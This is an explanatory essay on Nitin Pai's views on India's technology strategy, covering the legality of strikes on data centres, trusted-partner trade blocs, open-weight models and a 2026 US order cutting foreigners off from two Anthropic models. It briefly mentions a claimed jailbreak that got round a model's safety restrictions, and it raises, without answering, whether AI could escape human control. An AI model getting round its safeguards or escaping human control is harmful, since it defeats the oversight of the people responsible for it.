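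In a Mint column that April, Pai argued that technology companies entangled in military operations had become legitimate targets under international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight. He applied its two-part test, under which an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. He added that an attack must still be proportionate and take account of harm to civilians, and he distinguished civilian infrastructure from firms taking part in a campaign. In Kotasthane's summary of the column, companies cannot take the rewards of choosing a side and also keep civilian protection. Kotasthane cites Palantir's AI targeting tools and Microsoft's communications infrastructure for American and Israeli operations.

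Specialists in the law of war use the same test but apply it more narrowly. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* agrees that a data centre storing military intelligence or running military AI would qualify as a target. But this depends on how an army uses, or will use, the particular building. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make an Amazon building in the Gulf a target. A building where a company trained an AI model before the war is not a target either, unless the building still has a military use.

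The attacker also has to establish this before striking and, on the prevailing view, must presume that a building is civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy, but that role had to be established beforehand. No public evidence shows that any army was using the centres, and the United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data in the country or on its own bases. If no army was using the centres, and none was almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judges them likely war crimes.

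The distinction between civilian infrastructure and participating firms makes moral sense, but the law classifies objects and people, not whole companies. A Palantir server used to select targets may be a military objective even if the company's other property is not. Employees lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. Hickey, Glick and colleagues explain in *In the Line of Fire* (2026) that, under the Red Cross's interpretation, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause the relevant harm, would cause it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. An adversary might argue that an engineer refining a targeting model meets these conditions. A company accountant would not, and Palantir chief executive Alex Karp does not become a lawful target by saying that technology firms owe the American government their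 support.

Shared data centres are the hardest case. Hickey and colleagues explain that cloud companies may separate military and civilian data with software while keeping both on the same machines, and that physical separation is often impractical. On the prevailing view, military use can turn the entire building into a military objective. Just Security describes a disagreement over whether an attacker must then weigh damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel hold that it need not if it cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The Red Cross holds that it must, and that it must choose a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation, if one is feasible. The American position would therefore make American cloud companies easier to attack.

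The Red Cross's view would protect many data centres in practice. If an army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so the civilian damage is more likely to be excessive compared with that gain. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, goes further and says data centres should not count as lawful targets at all. It still wants operators and governments to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming targets.

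According to Kotasthane's summary, Pai advises India to depend less on foreign technology for critical systems and to spend more on defending what it cannot replace. The legal argument supports this only weakly, since an Indian bank's data centre does not become a lawful target just because its American owner serves the Pentagon elsewhere. The outages in the Gulf support it better, because customers there lost services whether or not the strikes were lawful. India also has more reason to fear that a supplier will cut it off than that an enemy will bomb the supplier. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from its cloud, even though Israel is a close American ally.

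### Trusted partners and open technology

Pai does not want India to make everything itself. In *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*, he calls technological sovereignty self-defeating because no country can match what the rest of the world invents. He also rejects unrestricted trade with China, which kept foreign media and software companies out of its market while its own firms sold freely abroad. His alternative is "bubbles of trust", which he proposed for the Quad, a partnership of India, the United States, Japan and Australia.

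He reasons that shared values and interests let these governments trust one another enough to open their technology markets, and that their different strengths make the exchange worthwhile. The United States leads in intellectual property, Japan in high-value manufacturing, Australia in niches such as quantum computing, and India in skilled people. They would begin with the information industries, from chips to online content, to avoid the long negotiations of a full trade agreement, and new members could join later. Governments would help finance infrastructure, work together on technical standards, give one another preferential access to chip-design tools, and leave most of the rest to private investors. Pai would keep China as a large trading partner because he considers replacing it neither practical nor desirable.

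He preferred this kind of cooperation to subsidies for self-sufficiency in chips. But in 2024 he endorsed Indian public support for basic chipmaking, noting that no country had built the industry without massive state help or while at odds with the United States. The two positions are compatible because he saw Indian factories as part of a shared supply chain and wanted India to make more use of East Asian suppliers.

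The Quad has found even modest cooperation difficult. Taipei Times (2025) notes that India rejected Japan's Osaka Track, an initiative on moving data across borders, and that India, Australia and Japan invest very little in one another's AI. Pai has since lost much of his trust in the United States, the Quad's leading member. He told the Associated Press for a story about Elon Musk's Starlink satellites that Indians had long known Beijing could use Chinese contractors as leverage. "Now it's no different with the Americans," he said, according to Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai quoted in AP News*.

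Under the November 2026 chip rule, for example, companies will need Washington's permission to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, because Chinese customers might rent them. The rule applies even though Singapore is a partner that works closely with the American armed forces. Washington may grant most of the licences, but it can also refuse them, and Singapore has no comparable control over anything the United States needs as badly.

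Such partnerships can survive export controls, but not on the basis Pai proposed. Each member would need to supply something the others would miss, so that cutting off a partner would also hurt the member that did it. Skilled people give India some of this leverage, though the United States can restrict their employment too, as it has done in China's chip industry. Pacific Forum's *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework* (2026) argues similarly about an American-led technology grouping, saying that India should build its technology on "negotiated strength". Partnerships built this way would be closer to Pai's realism than a bubble of trust is, and would probably last longer.

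Open technology needs less trust because once a company has published its source code under an open licence, anyone can keep using and improving their copy, even if the company or its government later turns hostile. Part of Pai's case in the information warfare paper is that open source, open protocols and open standards make it harder for a few firms to dominate the market and turn that dominance into political power. He also discussed the importance of open source and technology cooperation between Australia and India in the Australia India Institute's *Chats Over Chai*.

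But he does not think openness prevents governments from restricting technology. In the 2024 chip column he criticised Washington's "unwise moves" against RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor follows. The United States cannot make a published standard secret again, but it can stop American companies and engineers from helping others develop it. A country that designs a processor with RISC-V still needs a factory to make it, and the most advanced factories depend on the same few suppliers that gave Washington leverage over China.

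## What does he think India should do about AI?

Pai thinks India should give as much attention to spreading AI through its economy as to building it. He relies on openness here too, because a country can build safely on other people's models only if nobody can take them away. He reached this position over about two and a half years, starting with a suspicion about who would gain from regulation.

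### Steering before speed

In the summer of 2023, the leading AI companies were telling governments that their technology might be dangerous and asking for rules. In *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority*, Pai (2023) compared them with the incumbent telecom companies that had spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" twenty years earlier. He suspected that the AI companies, too, wanted regulation partly out of self-interest, to shut out new entrants and gain more influence over policy. If OpenAI and Google were really worried about their products, he wrote, they could stop developing them.

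He did not oppose all rules. That October the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto urging faster technological progress, and Pai answered on his blog with what he called a techno-optimist rejoinder. Echoing the manifesto's refrain, he summed up his position as "We believe that the steering wheel is more important than the accelerator". In *Technology and Policy*, Pai says that technology can amplify evil when done wrong, and gives the internet's basic protocols as an example of technology done right because they connected people in an open and egalitarian way.

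### From building to using

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Pai (2025), in *India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society*, concluded that American claims of unbeatable supremacy had been extravagant. He argued that since anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run a model near the state of the art, value would move from developing AI to diffusing it through the economy and society much earlier than people had expected.

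He reasons that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing, and changes every sector that adopts it. Its benefits compound, so countries and firms that adopt it early could stay ahead for a long time. He thinks public policy can influence how AI spreads. Two weeks before the column, he had proposed a cabinet committee on science and technology, which would give the government one place from which to steer that spread.

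The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the general argument at greater length. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Ding argues that with steam engines, electricity and computers, economic leadership went to the countries that spread the technology most broadly, and that this took decades. He is responding to a school that holds that the country with the leading companies in a new industry wins. Pai's point about compounding makes adoption more urgent than Ding's timescale suggests, because if early adopters keep their lead, India is in a race to use AI.

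Pai's case is strongest where something other than the quality of the model limits adoption. *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*, a paper by his colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, gives a good example. A farmer photographs a diseased crop and asks what to do. A specialised model trained on local pests and soils handles most of the task, and a small language model lets the farmer talk to it in her own language. A better frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, would hardly help, because the shortage is of local data, which in many cases nobody has collected. Farmers can pay little, so American companies have little incentive to collect it.

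The Indian government has taken a similar position. A background note from its Press Information Bureau describes India as pursuing an "AI diffusion" strategy across sectors at population scale.

### Many paths

Pai turned from the economy to diplomacy in *India's Paths To AI Power Will Be Many, Not One*, the lead essay in an issue that the foreign-affairs magazine India's World published just before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. He objects to the "breathless narrative" that presents AI as an existential, winner-takes-all race. He welcomes contributor Atul Mishra's reminder that AI has not changed the fundamental nature of world politics. A realist has good reason to welcome this, because if states still behave as they always have, a middling power can still protect itself in the usual ways, by drawing on other states' strength and making itself useful.

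In *From the Editor*, Happymon Jacob, the editor of India's World, sums up Pai's proposal as "sectoral plurilateralism", which he contrasts with grand doctrines. A plurilateral agreement binds the countries that choose to join, and a sectoral one covers a single field. Jacob does not name the sectors, but India might, for example, agree with one group of countries on chips and with another on medical AI. This approach requires less of India's partners than Pai's earlier "bubbles of trust" did, since they need to agree about only one thing at a time. It also suits Pai because he has lost faith in Washington and thinks the World Trade Organization is dead.

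Its weakness is that the countries that join cannot bind one that refuses. The United States matters most for AI models, and four months later it cut off all other countries.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company limited access to about forty organisations. All were American except Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The Indian government negotiated for access and, according to *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026), had only just obtained it when the order came.

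On 12 June the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut foreigners off from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited national security, after someone claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety restrictions. Anthropic chose not to build nationality checks at such short notice and withdrew both models worldwide.

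India was Anthropic's second-largest market. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* mentions a recent deal to equip 50,000 employees of the IT company TCS with Anthropic's software. But the suspension probably did only modest immediate damage. Anthropic's other models kept working. The two suspended models had been out for only days, according to Venkatesan (2026) in *US curbs on Anthropic's hot AI models are a wake-up call*, so few Indian firms can have come to depend on them. He also thought open-source alternatives could serve most purposes. By November Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public.

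The lasting effect is on what Indians can assume about their access to foreign AI. In *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (ThePrint, 2026), Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, and Soumitra Dutta, director of the Portulans Institute, point out that chip controls take months to have an effect, which gives buyers time to adjust, while a government can cut off a model at once. Bhandari's *Build, Not Buy* (2026) argues that India's diffusion strategy has rested on a comfortable belief that it will always be able to buy computing power abroad and run foreign models on it.

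Bhandari's criticism applies fully to a plan for India to rent the best American model and build applications on top, but less to Pai's 2025 column, which relied on open models. Washington could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but no government can switch off a model that an Indian company has already downloaded.

No response to the order by Nitin Pai has come to light. The Pai in the angriest Indian argument about it, which ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* (2026) describes, was the former Infosys executive Mohandas Pai, who defended India's IT companies and called frontier models a bubble. In August, however, Nitin Pai did co-write a paper with Pranay Kotasthane and Bharath Reddy on a closely related subject, which the Takshashila Institution published as *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*

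### How good are the open models?

Pai's claim that open models are close to the best is accurate enough for most purposes. His colleagues at the Takshashila Institution expect open models to lag behind the frontier but think the gap matters little for most uses. An Indian company that lost Fable 5 could therefore make do with a somewhat weaker open model.

Open models are a good substitute for Fable 5 in ordinary office work but a poor one for Mythos, because delay does real harm in cybersecurity. In *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, Rudra Chaudhuri (2026) of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, estimated in May that Chinese alternatives to Mythos might be seven to eighteen months behind. When a new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, organisations with early access can repair their software before a comparable model is available for anyone to download. An Indian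 bank that has to wait for the open model will start looking for its own weaknesses at the same time as criminals do.

Running an open model also takes chips, and García Herrero and Dutta note that India imports all its graphics processors. India therefore still depends on the companies that make the hardware, even though open models free it from depending on the companies that develop them.

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Chaudhuri says Indian developers care more about what they can do with these models than about the politics. If India relies on open models, it will therefore, for now, be building largely on the work of its main rival. This should worry Pai, who in January 2025, two weeks before the diffusion column, described TikTok as an information weapon in Beijing's hands. A chatbot that answers questions for millions of Indians could also influence what they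 think about a disputed border.

The comparison is limited because TikTok's owner can change what every user sees from one day to the next, whereas an Indian company that downloads a model has a fixed copy, which it can test and retrain. Kotasthane makes a similar distinction about hardware in the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026). He says India can use Chinese open models because they do not tie it to Chinese chips, and he recommends using American, Chinese and Indian models side by side.

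Beijing could still stop the supply of new Chinese open models. A later issue of India's World reported that China was considering export controls of its own on AI, and by November a Takshashila researcher was writing about China's curbs. If it did, India would keep the copies it had, but they would fall further behind every month. India could switch to American open models if American companies were still releasing good ones and Washington still allowed it.

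### Building at home or bargaining with Washington

Many Indians have concluded that their country needs its own frontier models. The journalist T. K. Arun was arguing this before the June order. His article *The Mythos Factor* (2026) compares Mythos to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of whichever government controls its maker. He thinks India needs advanced AI that no foreign power can withhold, because it wants strategic autonomy. He expects little from Indian companies, which spend very little on research, and wants the government to take the lead. After the order, Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, also called for self-reliance. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, compares India's position to the colonial trade in which it exported raw cotton and imported cloth. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure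 of AI success* (2026), he warns that India now exports data and imports intelligence.

Money is the main obstacle. Pai's Takshashila colleagues put the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, at about $1.2 billion over five years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital projects in 2025. After the June order Indians discussed a $5 billion fund, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, but Alphabet spent that much about every three weeks in 2025. An Indian frontier model would also still need foreign chips to train. In February 2026 Sarvam released two models, which an Indian team trained on government-supplied computers. ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) argues that the model is the easiest layer to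 build and the least decisive.

Arun is right that, however much training costs, nobody can withdraw a model India has trained itself, and the skills India gains will help it adapt other people's models. Debjani Ghosh, also of NITI Aayog, argues in a Carnegie Endowment article that India has to build AI and spread its use at the same time, because otherwise it will be spreading "imported intelligence" that may be cut off. Pai took a similar position in 2025, when he asked for equal attention to adoption and building. The practical disagreement is about whether India should try to match the frontier or settle for models a little behind it.

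Chaudhuri would rather secure access to the best American models by agreement. He proposes a "Trusted AI Corridor", in which the two governments would settle what assurances Indian users must give. He thinks India has bargaining power because Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion there in eight months, and New Delhi could make business harder for them if their best models were unavailable. But India is not an American treaty ally, and he recalls that past exceptions, such as the nuclear agreement of 2005–08, needed a strong push from the White House.

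He wrote this less than a month before the order, which made no exception even for allies. A corridor might still have helped, because Anthropic had no quick way to tell customers apart and withdrew the models from everyone. With a list of vetted Indian users, Washington could have issued a narrower order. But identifying users in advance also makes a cut-off easier. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Once companies have these controls, Washington will be able to shut out foreigners without cutting off Americans, and will have less reason to hesitate.

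Bhandari wants India to make something that the leading AI powers need. His example is ASML, which was a distant third in chip lithography in the 1990s, behind Nikon and Canon. It won its present monopoly by working with partners on a problem that others thought too expensive and speculative. For India he suggests advanced packaging, which stacks chips close together so that data travels faster between memory and processor. Much of this work uses older manufacturing processes and falls outside most American export controls. Building this capacity would take years and would not replace an AI model that India had lost access to, but it would give Washington a reason not to cut India off.

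García Herrero and Dutta come closest to Pai's plurilateralism. They propose a coalition that would combine computing from Taiwan and South Korea, energy from the Gulf, research and regulation from Europe, and data and engineers from India. Their first evidence is a working group on AI governance that India and France agreed to set up after the June order. The plan is much more ambitious than the one Jacob attributes to Pai. Its obvious weakness is that Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington has already pressed both to restrict chip sales to China. If Washington objected to the coalition, the members supplying the computing power would be among the first to waver. It would have less reason to object to smaller agreements, but these would protect India less.

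### Can a self-interested warning be true?

Indian concern about the dangers of AI grew in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) called for a body to test models for risk, warning that without one, other countries would decide what safety means for the developing world. On the same day, Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), named after the Indian principle of non-violence, argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

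The suspicion Pai expressed in 2023 is not a sufficient reason to reject such calls, because a company can profit from a warning that is also correct. Anthropic, for example, had an interest in presenting its Mythos model as extraordinarily powerful, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, tested it and found that it could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, doing work that takes professionals days.

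His own realism also weakens his argument that worried companies could simply stop. A state that fears an arms race does not disarm alone, because its rivals would carry on. For the same reason, an AI company may keep building a technology it fears, and it may ask for regulation because only a government can make all its competitors slow down. A company using fear to protect its market would behave the same way, so a company's motive cannot be inferred from this behaviour.

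He had suspected the leading companies of asking for rules partly to protect their own position. In June, however, alarm about safety led the American government to shut down a leading company's best products, and the company lost business. Foreigners still lost access, so he was right that fear can lead to such restrictions.

Pai has written little about catastrophic risk since then. None of the posts listed on his blog between September 2023 and April 2024, or between July 2024 and April 2025, has a title on the subject. The closest is a February 2024 column in which he argues that science fiction should move beyond dystopias because people create the future they imagine. The dangers he writes about come from people with too much power, such as monopolists, propagandists and hostile governments. He has not said whether he thinks AI itself could escape human control.

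An Indian safety institute would serve Pai's aims whatever the answer. British officials could judge Anthropic's claims about Mythos because Britain had a body able to test the model, the only body outside the United States that received it at the start. Bhandari thinks India might have earned early access with similar institutions. An Indian institute could also examine Chinese open models before Indian banks and hospitals installed them. The government would then have its own evidence about what a model can do and would not need to guess at the motives of the company selling it.
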